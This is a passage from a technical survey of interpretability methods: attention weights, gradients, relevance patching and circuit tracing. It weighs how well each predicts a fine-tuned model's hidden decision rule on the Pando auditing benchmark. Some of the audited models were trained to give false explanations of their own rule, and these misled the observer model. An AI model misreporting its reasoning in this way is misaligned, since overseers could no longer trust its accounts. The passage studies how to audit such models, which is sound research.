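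Their shuffling result is less likely to carry over to decoders, because decoders tend to have *attention sinks*, tokens that attract large weights regardless of their meaning. The usual sink is the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) shows that its key and value vectors are unusually short, but its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so it still gets a high weight. The start marker in the car example works the same way. Shuffling would move most of the weight from the sink's short value vector to ordinary ones, which would probably disrupt the model badly.

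Attention sinks make raw weights harder to compare. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that the weight on the first token in Llama-2-7B jumps at around layer 2, and that sinks appear even in sequences of random tokens. Ignoring the first token doesn't always solve the problem. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that behave normally up to layer 22 and then turn into sinks.

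The weight on a sink may still be informative. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks keep models from mixing information between tokens too much. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the first token adds little to the hidden state, so a lower weight there could indicate that other tokens contain information the head uses.

Some newer designs reduce sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a learned gate that multiplies the output of each head, so the model can reduce a head's output without using a sink. With this gate, the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS adds a learned term to the denominator of the attention formula, so the weights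 on real tokens can add up to less than 1. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still found first-token sinks in the middle layers of the 20-billion-parameter version, although *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the added term as eliminating the sink. An observer therefore has to check each model for sinks.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's point about purpose also still holds. Attention weights are useful for predicting decisions if they improve predictions beyond a good baseline, even if they aren't a unique or complete explanation. The simple network was an early test of this, except that it was trained to predict the correct label instead of the classifier's own prediction.

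### Learning which heads to rely on

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, trained a predictor on attention weights to estimate which parts of a prompt influenced a model's response. They call the method AT2. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini had to find a kicker's shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. One head in layer 19 put high weights on the three distances of his field goals, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging all the heads would bury the useful one, so AT2 learns a coefficient θ for each head:

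score of a source = Σ over heads of θ_head × attention from the response to the source

A source can be a token or a sentence. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid each source with a probability of one half and measured how likely the model was to still write the same response. Training adjusts the coefficients θ to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the visible sources and the log-odds of the response. They used 2,000 examples and hid sources in 32 random ways for each, which took about 64,000 runs of the model. The same coefficients then work for new prompts.

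Two tests of AT2 measured how much the probability of the response fell without the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effect of hiding random sets of sources. AT2 consistently beat both the average over all heads and a baseline that used gradients. It roughly matched a method that fits a new predictor to each prompt, which needs at least 32 extra runs per prompt for similar accuracy. For Phi-3.5-mini, the plain average did quite badly, which means much of the benefit came from learning which heads to use.

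AT2 also takes less than half as long as one ordinary run of the model, even when it has to recompute the attention weights. Removing the passages with the lowest scores improved the models' answers to questions that require combining two passages. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

AT2 needs a model's response before it can estimate which sources in the context made that response more likely, so it doesn't predict decisions. If a model said "yes" to buying a BMW, AT2 could estimate how much the probability of that answer would fall if the price were removed from the context, but not whether the model will recommend buying a Toyota.

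### Detecting unsupported answers

Many researchers use attention weights to detect *hallucinations*, which are statements that the input or the facts don't support. For models that answer from a supplied passage, *AggTruth* (2025) adds up the attention weights from newly generated tokens to the passage and feeds the totals to a detector. *HalluZig* (2026) treats the attention between tokens as a network, tracks how its structure changes from layer to layer, and reports better detection than strong baselines on several datasets.

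How well attention weights detect a model's errors depends on the type of error. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) compared attention scores with methods that sample several answers and check whether they agree in meaning. Attention to the input worked best when the answer contradicted the input or the input was ambiguous. Sampling required more computation but was particularly effective when the model lacked the relevant knowledge. This makes sense because attention weights can show whether the model drew on a passage, but not whether a fact it recalled is true.

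Models that process images or sound allow similar checks. *PAS* (2025) found that models describing an image attend more to the words they have already written when they mention an object that isn't there. It uses the share of attention on those words as the detection score, which requires no extra runs of the model. In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026), the attention of one head in the speech model Voxtral-3B moved steadily along the recording during a correct transcription but fell back to the beginning during a hallucinated one.

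Among these detectors, *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) comes closest to predicting a decision. It divides each head's attention among four sources, measures how far each head departs from its usual pattern in faithful answers, and combines these departures in a classifier. On yes-or-no questions about images, it takes these measurements at the token that contains the answer, but it predicts whether the answer is wrong rather than whether it is yes or no.

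All six detectors predict errors, so even a very accurate one wouldn't show that attention weights predict what a model will choose. Attention weights also may not show what the answer depends on. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026), another error detector, therefore masks the most attended parts of the image and measures how much the probability of the same word changes. Like AT2, it uses an intervention to get information that the weights leave out.

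### Why a head attends to a token

Two newer methods break the weights down into the properties of tokens that cause them. Friedman and colleagues start from SAE features of the hidden states that go into a head. Each pair of features, one at the current token and one at an earlier token, adds to or subtracts from the attention between those tokens. The earlier feature also has a value score for how strongly it promotes a given feature of the head's output. The method combines these scores into rules that relate the input features to the output features.

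In GPT-2 small, one output feature mostly follows an "if … then" rule, becoming active at "then" when "if" appeared earlier. Other rules describe what must be absent. For example, a feature for the end of web addresses weakens when "twitter" appears in the text, because that word draws attention away from the token that activates the feature. A large attention weight can therefore mean that a token is suppressing an output. Some rules involve counting, so that one feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

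Friedman and colleagues tested whether "if … then" rules could predict when an output feature is active. About 100 rules described most features well, but the fit was worse in later layers. The test was also fairly easy, because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that didn't activate it at all. The rules predicted the activity of features inside the model rather than the model's decisions.

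Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, don't need an SAE. They combine the matrices that produce a head's queries and keys into one matrix Ω and use a standard decomposition to write the attention score, before it becomes a weight, as a sum:

rᵀΩs = Σₖ (r · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · s)

Here r is the hidden state of the current token, and s is the hidden state of the token it may attend to. The directions uₖ and vₖ are called *singular vectors*, and σₖ is the strength of the kth pair. A term is large only if r has a large component along uₖ and s has a large component along vₖ, so each term works like a test for a pair of properties.

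Every matrix has a decomposition like this, so the singular vectors needn't mean anything. Franco and colleagues therefore trained a small artificial model in which they knew the features. When its attention head had to attend to tokens with certain pairs of features, the singular vectors lined up with those features. They also proved that, for a single pair, the singular vectors match the features exactly if the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximately if the spread is not too far from even.

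In real language models, Franco and colleagues could test only indirectly whether the singular vectors match features. If they do, a few terms should account for most of the attention to a token. The study looked at heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M that help the models identify which of two people a sentence refers to. In Pythia, one to four terms were typically enough to explain why a head attended more to one token than to the others. The pattern disappeared when the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random, so a few large strengths alone couldn't explain it. This supports the match but doesn't show what any direction means, and the study didn't test whether the directions predict the models' answers.

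### Little evidence on held-out decisions

There is very little direct evidence that attention weights help predict a model's decisions on new inputs. None of the attribution methods, detectors or decompositions above was tested on that task, and an automated search on the *Pando* models tried attention weights without success. That failure doesn't rule out a better way of using them. The successes elsewhere don't offset it, though, because they were on different tasks.

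A natural direct test would use a version of AT2 that treats each field of a car description as a source. The scores on the ten known cars might then show which fields the model relied on. Training the coefficients on the cars themselves would exceed the query budget, because every run with a field hidden reveals more about the model's answers. Coefficients trained on general text would avoid this problem, but they would need to still work after the model had been trained on its hidden rule. Even then, a high score for price would only help the observer choose the right field, not find the price at which the answer changes from yes to no.

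## Tracing a decision back with gradients, relevance scores and circuits

Gradients can rank the fields of a car description by their influence on a decision without rerunning the model on altered descriptions. A single backward pass from the model's answer scores every token. However, a plain gradient can poorly predict how changing a field would affect the decision. Newer methods adjust the backward pass to correct this, or trace the decision through the model's internal components.

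### From the answer back to the fields

The backward pass starts from Δ, the yes-minus-no logit difference. For each token t with embedding eₜ, Zhong and colleagues compute

sₜ = ‖∂Δ/∂eₜ‖

The derivative is a vector, and its length sₜ measures how fast Δ would change if the embedding moved slightly in the direction Δ is most sensitive to. A field's score is the sum of sₜ over its tokens. For example, suppose embeddings have two entries. If the brand is one token with gradient (0.3, −0.4), it scores 0.5. If the price is two tokens with gradients (0.6, 0.8) and (0, −0.5), it scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

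Adding up token scores favours fields with many tokens, such as long numbers, which may partly explain why fields have different baseline scores. Across 80 car models, price had an average gradient score of 45.6 when the model's rule ignored it, while colour averaged 25.8 when the rule used it.

The score is a length, so it is never negative, and a high score for price doesn't show whether expensive cars are more or less likely to get a yes. Like an attention score, it doesn't give the threshold either. Keeping the whole gradient wouldn't solve this on its own, because a small step in embedding space doesn't correspond to a slightly more expensive car. The observer has to work out the direction of the effect and the threshold from the known decisions.

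### Where plain gradients go wrong

A gradient describes the response to a tiny change, which can be very different from the response to a large one. Suppose Δ depends on fuel economy m, in miles per gallon (mpg), as

Δ = 5 tanh((32 − m)/4)

This curve falls steeply around 32 mpg and levels off near 5 at lower mpg and near −5 at higher mpg. At 31 mpg, one extra mile per gallon lowers Δ by about 1.2. At 20 mpg, where the curve has flattened (called *saturation*), it lowers Δ by only about 0.01, although fuel economy determines the decision in both cases.

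Gradients also tend to be noisy in large networks (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025, *RelP*). Averaging over several inputs reduces the noise but doesn't remove errors that all the inputs share.

Normalisation layers cause such errors. They divide a hidden state by a measure of its size, so making the whole vector larger barely changes the output. For example, suppose a layer divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, and Δ is the first entry of the result, 0.6. The gradient of Δ with respect to the original vector is (0.128, −0.096). Multiplying each entry by its gradient, a common way to assign credit, gives 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero even though Δ is 0.6.

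### Swapping activations

*Activation patching* avoids gradients by making a real change inside the model. It needs two inputs, for example a car with 25 mpg that the model approves and an otherwise identical car with 55 mpg that it rejects. The researcher runs the model on both, then reruns it on the first car with the output of one component, such as an attention head, replaced by its output from the second. If a and a′ are the two outputs, the effect of the component is

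effect = Δ(a′) − Δ(a)

Researchers judge faster methods against activation patching because it directly measures the effect of replacing a component's activation. But it needs a separate run for every component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts 234 attention heads and feed-forward blocks in Gemma 2 2B, and more than 229,000 neurons in each of the models it compares.

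*Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects with two ordinary runs and one backward pass:

estimate = (a′ − a) · ∂Δ/∂a

The estimate assumes that Δ changes at a constant rate from a to a′. In the fuel economy example, going from 20 to 44 mpg lowers Δ by almost 10, but the gradient at 20 mpg predicts a drop of only 0.3.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured these errors on 14 pairings of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 7 to 69 per cent of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated one attention head by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th. Most of the error comes from how the later layers respond to the change. Zhang and Wang therefore add a second-order term:

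corrected estimate = (a′ − a) · ∂Δ/∂a + ½ (a′ − a)ᵀH(a′ − a)

H contains the second derivatives of Δ with respect to a, and computing the term takes one extra backward pass. On a task about names, the correction reduced GPT-2's error from 18 to 12 per cent, or to 3 per cent when the change was split into five smaller steps. For Pythia-410M, the single-step correction raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent because the change was too large for the approximation. Using five steps brought the error down to 18 per cent. Even with five steps, the error on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B fell only from 52 to 41 per cent.

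### Relevance patching

*Relevance patching* (RelP) keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a different set of coefficients, ρ:

estimate = (a′ − a) · ρ

The coefficients come from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which distributes the output's value backward through the layers and is designed to keep the total constant. To compute them, the researcher runs an ordinary backward pass but treats certain quantities as fixed.

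In a normalisation layer, RelP fixes the divisor. For the vector (3, 4), the divisor is 5, so the first output has coefficients (0.2, 0). Multiplying these by the entries gives credits of 0.6 and 0, which add up to the correct total. Activation functions such as GELU multiply a number by a factor that depends on that number, and RelP fixes this factor too. Some models, including Gemma, also multiply two varying quantities in their feed-forward layers. The ordinary method would credit the full product to each quantity and double the total, so RelP halves both credits. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also describe a rule that fixes the attention weights, but they didn't use it in their tests.

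These changes mean that ρ is no longer the true rate of change of Δ, so the case for RelP depends on how well it matches activation patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to", where the second prompt of each pair swaps the names. Here Δ was the logit difference between the two names. These are some of the correlations with activation patching:

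| Model | Component outputs | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Feed-forward | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| GPT-2 Large | Hidden states | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Feed-forward | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Attention | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Hidden states | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | Feed-forward | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2-7B | Hidden states | 0.230 | 0.549 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons, but its success on GPT-2 Large's feed-forward outputs is an extreme case. For Gemma 2 2B, the model used in *Pando*, attribution patching already worked well on everything except the hidden states. RelP was least accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, which is a bad sign for auditing even larger models.

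Zhong and colleagues use RelP without a contrast car, so there is no a′ − a. They apply RelP's backward rules back to the token embeddings, take the length of the resulting vector for each token, and add up the lengths within a field. The total measures only general sensitivity, whereas a contrast would give a signed estimate for a particular change, such as from 55 to 25 mpg.

The correlations with activation patching therefore don't validate this use of RelP, but the *Pando* models provide direct evidence for it. Across the 80 car models, the RelP score for mpg averaged 18.1 when the rule used mpg and 3.4 when it didn't. All ten fields scored higher when the rule used them, by factors from 1.6 for the year to more than 5 for colour. RelP also improved predictions more than any other internal signal Zhong and colleagues compared.

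### A rule that uses only fuel economy

One of the car models has a rule that depends only on mpg. Its ten known decisions are four approvals, for cars with 25 to 30 mpg, and six rejections, for cars with 35 to 59 mpg. Zhong and colleagues show the highest RelP scores for five of these cars:

| Car's mpg | Decision | Score for mpg | Highest score among other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | no | 43.1 | 17.0 (horsepower) |
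| 55 | no | 29.6 | 11.1 (horsepower) |
| 58 | no | 29.6 | 12.9 (horsepower) |
| 30 | yes | 2.5 | 6.5 (price) |
| 25 | yes | at most 2.5 | 9.0 (price) |

Averaged over all ten cars, mpg, the field the model uses, scores 20.7, well ahead of horsepower at 9.8, the year at 7.0 and price at 6.4. Someone who saw only the two approved cars would wrongly conclude that the model decides by price, even though those cars' price scores are close to 7.3, the average for price in models that ignore it.

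Saturation doesn't easily explain why mpg scores so low on approved cars. If saturation were the cause, mpg should score high on the car with 30 mpg, which must be close to the threshold, and low on the car with 58 mpg. Perhaps the model answers yes by default, and some part of it becomes active at high mpg and pushes the answer towards no. At low mpg that part would be inactive, so hardly any gradient would pass through it. Nobody seems to have tested this, but if it is right, an observer would need to average over both approvals and rejections.

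The average also gives more weight to inputs with large gradients. The four highest scores add up to 80.4 for the car with 35 mpg and 20.5 for the one with 30 mpg. The weighting helped in this case because mpg scored highest on the cars with large scores. A field that mattered only on inputs with small gradients could go unnoticed in the average.

The scores don't include the threshold, but the known decisions show that it lies between 30 and 35 mpg. GPT-5.1 proposed the rule of approving cars with at most 32 mpg, which correctly predicted 97 per cent of the held-out decisions. A simple search could have found this rule without the scores, since mpg is the only field that separates the ten cars perfectly.

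The scores can help more when the rule is more complex, but the observer still has to use them well. In the model from the field F1 example, the three fields in the rule had the highest average scores (drivetrain 14.2, horsepower 12.4 and colour 7.7). The year came next with 6.3, which is too close to colour's score to show that the rule includes colour but not the year. GPT-5.1 left out horsepower despite its high score.

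GPT-5.1 also received the model's continuation for each car, such as "no, because the mpg is 35". This continuation doesn't independently confirm the scores, because the program had already written "mpg" into the start of the sentence and the model only had to add the value. The program supplied the field in this way whenever its score was more than 1.5 times the next highest. The same procedure produced "yes, because the price is $61,135" for the car with 25 mpg.

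### Objections to attribution

Some attribution methods produce plausible results that don't depend on what the model has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and checked whether the highlighted parts of the image changed. Plain gradients passed this *sanity check*, but guided backpropagation, which alters the backward pass, highlighted nearly the same parts with random weights as with trained ones. RelP also alters the backward pass, so it needs a similar check. *Pando* provides one because its car models all start from the same weights and read the same kinds of prompts, but learn different rules. RelP's score for mpg is five times as high when the rule uses mpg as when it doesn't, which wouldn't happen if RelP responded only to the text.

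There are also mathematical limits. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that many popular attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour. Their theorem covers methods that are linear and *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and on some baseline input. With a single field, such as price, a complete method has no choice:

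score = Δ(price) − Δ(baseline price)

Suppose two models have the same Δ at $50,000 and at a baseline of $20,000, but one switches its answer at $51,000 and the other never does. A complete method gives both the same score at $50,000, so the score can't show which model will reject a slightly more expensive car.

The lengths that Zhong and colleagues use aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Even so, a gradient at one price doesn't determine the answer at another. The theorem allows for almost any function a large network could represent, whereas the rules in *Pando* are shallow trees and the observer also knows ten decisions. This difference better explains why attribution can help on average with simple rules, even though it offers no guarantee. There is less reason to expect it to help with rules that have many exceptions.

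The hardest objection to answer is that a decision may not depend on any particular token. For example, a model might be more cautious with users who seem young, and infer their age from spelling, tone and topic together. The token scores would then be small and spread across the whole message, and adding them up within a named field would not reveal the rule. Every field in *Pando* has a name and a place in the prompt, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions may depend on features that don't. An observer could instead attribute the decision to the model's internal features, one of which might represent a young user.

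### Circuit tracing with transcoders

*Circuit tracing*, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, attributes a decision to internal features and to the connections between them. It relies on *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but use the input x of a feed-forward layer to predict the layer's output:

output ≈ g₁(x)d₁ + g₂(x)d₂ + … + constant

As in an SAE, each g is a feature's strength and each d is its direction. Replacing the feed-forward layers with transcoders gives a *replacement model*, whose features can be easier to interpret than neurons. The transcoders don't reproduce each layer's output exactly, so the method adds the missing part back as an error term, which makes the replacement model's output match the original model's on the input under study.

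The method then fixes the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values on that input. The input to each feature becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors:

contribution of feature i to feature j = gᵢ × (effect of one unit of dᵢ on the input to feature j)

This is the same product as in the gradient weighting of SAE features, but with the input to another feature in place of Δ. In the *attribution graph*, the nodes are the tokens, active features, error terms and output logits, and the edges are these contributions. Ideally, an observer could follow a path from the digits of the price through an "expensive car" feature to the answer "no".

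Some of the computation is missing from this graph. An error node shows that something contributed to the answer, but not what it was. These errors can be important. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues traced circuits of SAE features in Pythia-70M and found that about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance at matching verbs to their subjects, but removing the error nodes for the hidden states severely disrupted that performance.

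The graph also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't show why a head attended to the price. This could matter in *Pando*, where fine-tuning changed only the query and value matrices in the attention heads. But the RelP scores in the mpg example also treat attention weights as fixed and still identify the right field, so this is unlikely to be the main problem.

Another possible problem is that the transcoders come from the original Gemma model, before it was fine-tuned to judge cars. Zhong and colleagues tried mixing general text into the fine-tuning to keep the model closer to the original. This didn't make SAE features significantly more useful, but the paper doesn't report the same test for circuit tracing.

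Converting the graph to text for GPT-5.1 loses more information. Zhong and colleagues listed each feature with its token position, strength and a short description, along with the edge weights. The text was so long that they kept only features relevant to the fields and cut it to about 200,000 tokens. RelP needs only ten field scores per car. Circuit tracing didn't reliably improve GPT-5.1's predictions, but we can't tell from this test whether the graph lacked the rule or GPT-5.1 couldn't find it in the text.

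### How well circuits hold up

Most research on circuits doesn't test whether they help predict new decisions. It tests *faithfulness*, which is how much of the model's behaviour remains when only the circuit is active:

faithfulness = (Δ with only the circuit − Δ with nothing) / (Δ with the full model − Δ with nothing)

"Nothing" usually means replacing every component's output with its average. A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's Δ on this measure.

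*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that attribution and methods that learn which components to keep were better than other approaches at finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on this benchmark, reports that combining several methods or filtering out components with unstable contributions was particularly effective.

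Many methods score the connections between components instead of the components themselves. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes a common improvement, which averages gradients along a path between two inputs instead of using a single gradient. But gradient-based approximations still fail on some tasks. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies errors with balanced parentheses, first tried attribution patching on connections. The resulting circuits weren't reasonably faithful, so it used activation patching instead.

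Even a circuit that is necessary for a task may reveal little about it. Li and Subramani used RelP and a version of attribution patching with averaged gradients to look for circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. They kept the top 10 per cent of components for each example and defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of its examples.

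For circuits found with averaged gradients, removing a task's own circuit of attention heads and feed-forward blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. For circuits found with RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 feed-forward blocks and three attention heads, one of which was an attention sink. These components seem to perform general functions that the model needs for almost any task.

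The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23 per cent of the components that appeared in either circuit, while the averaged-gradient circuits for two different tasks shared 56 per cent. Anyone who presents a circuit as the explanation of a decision should therefore check whether another method finds the same one.

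Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their task. Removing a task's own neurons did 27 to 29 points more damage than removing another task's. But these circuits varied between examples, and neurons that appeared in at least half of the examples made up only about 4 per cent of a typical circuit. SAE features in Gemma-2-2B were only slightly more consistent. A detailed circuit from one known car might therefore explain the decision about that car well but have little in common with the circuit for the next car.

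## How the signals compare on the same models

Most studies of an internal signal use their own models, tasks and baselines, so their scores don't show which signal is best. Zhong and colleagues compared several signals on the same 720 *Pando* models, with the same ten known decisions for each model. Only plain gradients and RelP improved predictions on new inputs in all three groups of models. The reason is harder to determine because the methods differ in more than the signal they use.

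### The scores

Each number in this table is a percentage averaged over 240 models. The columns separate models that learned no explanations, models that learned true ones and models that learned false ones.

| Method | Accuracy, none | Accuracy, true | Accuracy, false | Field F1, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
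| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Prefilled explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Tree voting | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |

RelP beat the examples-only baseline by 4.7, 6.4 and 3.7 points in the three groups, and plain gradients beat it by 2.6 to 2.9. SAE features and the logit lens never beat it by more than half a point. Zhong and colleagues write that all the other internal tools stayed within about a point of the baseline, but their table shows circuit tracing 1.7 points below it on models without explanations and 2.3 points below it on models with true ones. The long text of the circuit-tracing graph may have distracted GPT-5.1 from the examples.

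The row for SAE features shows the best of five ways to select them. In the two scenarios where Zhong and colleagues tried all five, accuracy on models without explanations ranged from 72.3 to 74.5 per cent, compared with 74.0 per cent for the examples alone. Reporting the best of five slightly favours SAEs, so a poor selection method doesn't explain their poor result.

The 90 per cent confidence interval for each accuracy extends about two points on either side. Some of this uncertainty comes from rules that are hard for every method, so the differences between methods are probably more certain than they appear from the separate intervals.

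Differences between the columns are less certain. Tree voting does not use a model's explanation, and the same random procedure generates the hidden rules in all three groups, but tree voting's accuracy varies from 76.3 to 78.5 per cent. A two-point gap between columns may only mean that one group had easier rules or more helpful examples.

The prefilled explanations changed accuracy by much more than that, from 81.8 per cent when they were true to 73.1 when they were false. With false explanations, GPT-5.1 also wrongly included fields from the false rule 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent expected by chance. With RelP scores there was no significant bias of this kind (5.7 per cent, compared with 5.1 by chance). These models must encode something about the false rule, because they can recite it. RelP starts from the yes-minus-no difference, which may be why it didn't pick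 up the false rule's fields.

### More fields, fewer examples

The advantage of RelP depends on how many fields the rule uses. These are the percentages for models without explanations:

| Fields in the rule | Accuracy, RelP | Accuracy, examples only | Field F1, RelP | Field F1, examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.6 | 94.4 | 98.6 | 92.5 |
| 2 | 90.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 | 75.5 |
| 3 | 70.9 | 64.5 | 67.9 | 44.5 |
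| 4 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 34.0 |

RelP's lead in field F1 grows from 6.1 points to 22.7, but its lead in accuracy falls to 3.6 points for the most complex rules. Knowing the right fields is not enough to predict decisions when there are so few examples. A rule with four fields has 16 end points, each with its own yes or no. If all the end points are equally likely, ten random inputs reach on average

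16 × (1 − (15/16)¹⁰) ≈ 7.6

of them. Even an observer who knew every field and threshold would have to guess the answers at the rest. If half of those guesses were right, the observer's accuracy would be about 74 per cent. For three fields, the same calculation gives about 87 per cent.

GPT-5.1 stayed well below these limits, partly because its rules were too short. For rules with four fields, 81 per cent of the fields it named with RelP were correct, but it found only 46 per cent of the fields in the rule. The prompt included instructions to give a concise rule and use Occam's razor, which may have encouraged it to leave out fields. With only the examples, it scored 57.2 per cent, slightly below the 59.0 per cent from copying the decision on the most similar known input.

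Zhong and colleagues also varied the query budget from 3 to 50 known decisions. With three decisions, RelP led the examples-only baseline by about 10 points on models with no explanations or false ones. As the budget grew, every method improved and the gaps narrowed, though the ranking stayed much the same. Internal signals are therefore most useful when known decisions are hard to obtain.

The benefit of gradient methods holds across scenarios and prompt formats. On models without explanations, RelP beat the baseline by 6.2 points for cars, 3.4 for films and 4.6 for policy violations. For the car models, Zhong and colleagues also trained versions on a single prose format and on plain lists of fields and values. RelP and plain gradients beat the examples in all nine combinations of format and explanation type.

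However, RelP beat plain gradients in only five of the nine. With the single prose format and no explanations, RelP's lead over the examples shrank to 2.2 points. The evidence that gradient methods help is therefore stronger than the evidence that RelP is better than plain gradients.

### What the scores depend on

To find out why the methods differ, Zhong and colleagues analysed the tools' outputs directly, without GPT-5.1. For the 80 car models without explanations, they converted each tool's output on each known car into one score per field. Then, for the five fields with two possible values, they measured how much of the variation in these scores they could explain from the field, its value, and whether the model's rule used that field.

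A simple way to write such a *variance decomposition* is

score = field effect + value effect + rule effect + remainder

The share of variance that the effects explain together is

R² = 1 − variance of the remainder / variance of the scores

Zhong and colleagues add the effects one at a time and credit each with the increase in R².

Suppose one tool gives colour and condition each a score of 10 if the rule uses it and 2 if it doesn't. The rule effect then explains all the variance, and you can tell the rule from the scores. If another tool always gives colour a 2 and condition a 10, the field effect explains all the variance. Its scores vary just as much but are useless for finding the rule.

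| Source of the scores | Which field | Which value | In the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 |
| Plain gradients | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| SAE, strongest features | 0.102 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| SAE, rarity weighting | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| SAE, gradient weighting | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Whether the model's learned rule uses a field explains more than half of the variance in RelP scores, but at most 2.3 per cent of the variance in logit lens and SAE scores. Almost half of the variance in logit lens scores comes from which field is being scored, an effect that would be the same whatever rule the model had learned.

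In a second test, Zhong and colleagues calculated how well the scores for each of the ten fields separated models whose rule used that field from models whose rule ignored it. The average AUROC was 0.90 for RelP and 0.85 for plain gradients, but about 0.50 for the logit lens and every SAE method. Because this test compares scores for the same field across models, it doesn't penalise a tool for always giving condition a high score. The logit lens still did no better than chance on average, so its preference for certain fields isn't hiding a useful signal.

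Plain gradients did nearly as well as RelP on this test despite explaining only a third as much variance through the rule. A likely reason is that a few very large gradients add a lot of variance but hardly affect the ranking. Ranking scores within each field might therefore work almost as well with plain gradients as with RelP.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that gradients track decision computation, while most other tools mainly reflect task representation. The conclusion about gradients is convincing because their scores differ consistently between models that use a field and models that don't. The conclusion about the other tools depends on how they converted those tools' outputs into field scores.

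### Other reasons for the gap

An SAE method scores a field using only the features whose automatic descriptions mention that field, so a feature that affects the decision is left out if its description is about something else. With gradient weighting, the descriptions mentioned a given field only 0.2 to 0.3 times per car on average, and almost never mentioned fuel economy. A score that is nearly always zero will have an AUROC of about 0.5 regardless of what the features encode.

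One model approved used cars and rejected new ones. For a used BMW that it approved, the last-layer features with the largest gradient-weighted scores were described in terms of artistic expressions, legal standards and scientific terminology. Such descriptions wouldn't help GPT-5.1 find the rule, but the features could still be related to the car's condition. A fairer comparison with gradients would add up the feature scores at each field's tokens and ignore the descriptions.

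The test also puts the logit lens at a disadvantage. It scores each field by the average logit of the field's name, such as "colour", at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to write yes or no. The word "colour" probably won't become more likely there just because the rule uses colour. The lens shows at which layer the yes or no emerges, but the observer already knows the answer for these ten cars.

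Circuit tracing fits the conclusion least well. It is supposed to trace the computation from the tokens to the answer, yet it had the lowest accuracy of the internal tools on models without explanations. The variance decomposition can't explain this result because it doesn't include circuit tracing. Gradient-weighted SAE features also start from Δ and also fail, so starting from the decision is evidently not enough to predict it well.

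Part of the explanation may be that gradient methods provide information in a more convenient form. For each car, RelP and plain gradients give GPT-5.1 a score for every field and a sentence explaining that higher-scoring fields are more likely to be in the rule. The logit lens gives it 50 tokens for each of 26 layers, and the SAE method gives it about 20 features per layer. Zhong and colleagues suggest finding better ways to present the output of circuit tracing.

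*Pando* also favours gradient methods because each field has its own tokens, so adding up token scores directly gives a score for each field. Gradient methods might lose much of their advantage on rules that don't depend on named fields.

The SAEs have another handicap because, like the transcoders, they come from the original Gemma model. When Zhong and colleagues mixed web text into the fine-tuning, SAE features led the baseline by 1.7 points, the logit lens by 4.4 and RelP by 8.6. When they used instruction-following data instead, SAE features trailed the baseline by 0.5 points and the logit lens by 1.1. These differences may be noise, since each mixture has only 60 models, but the logit lens's 4.4-point lead is nearly as large as RelP's in the main comparison and is worth trying to replicate.

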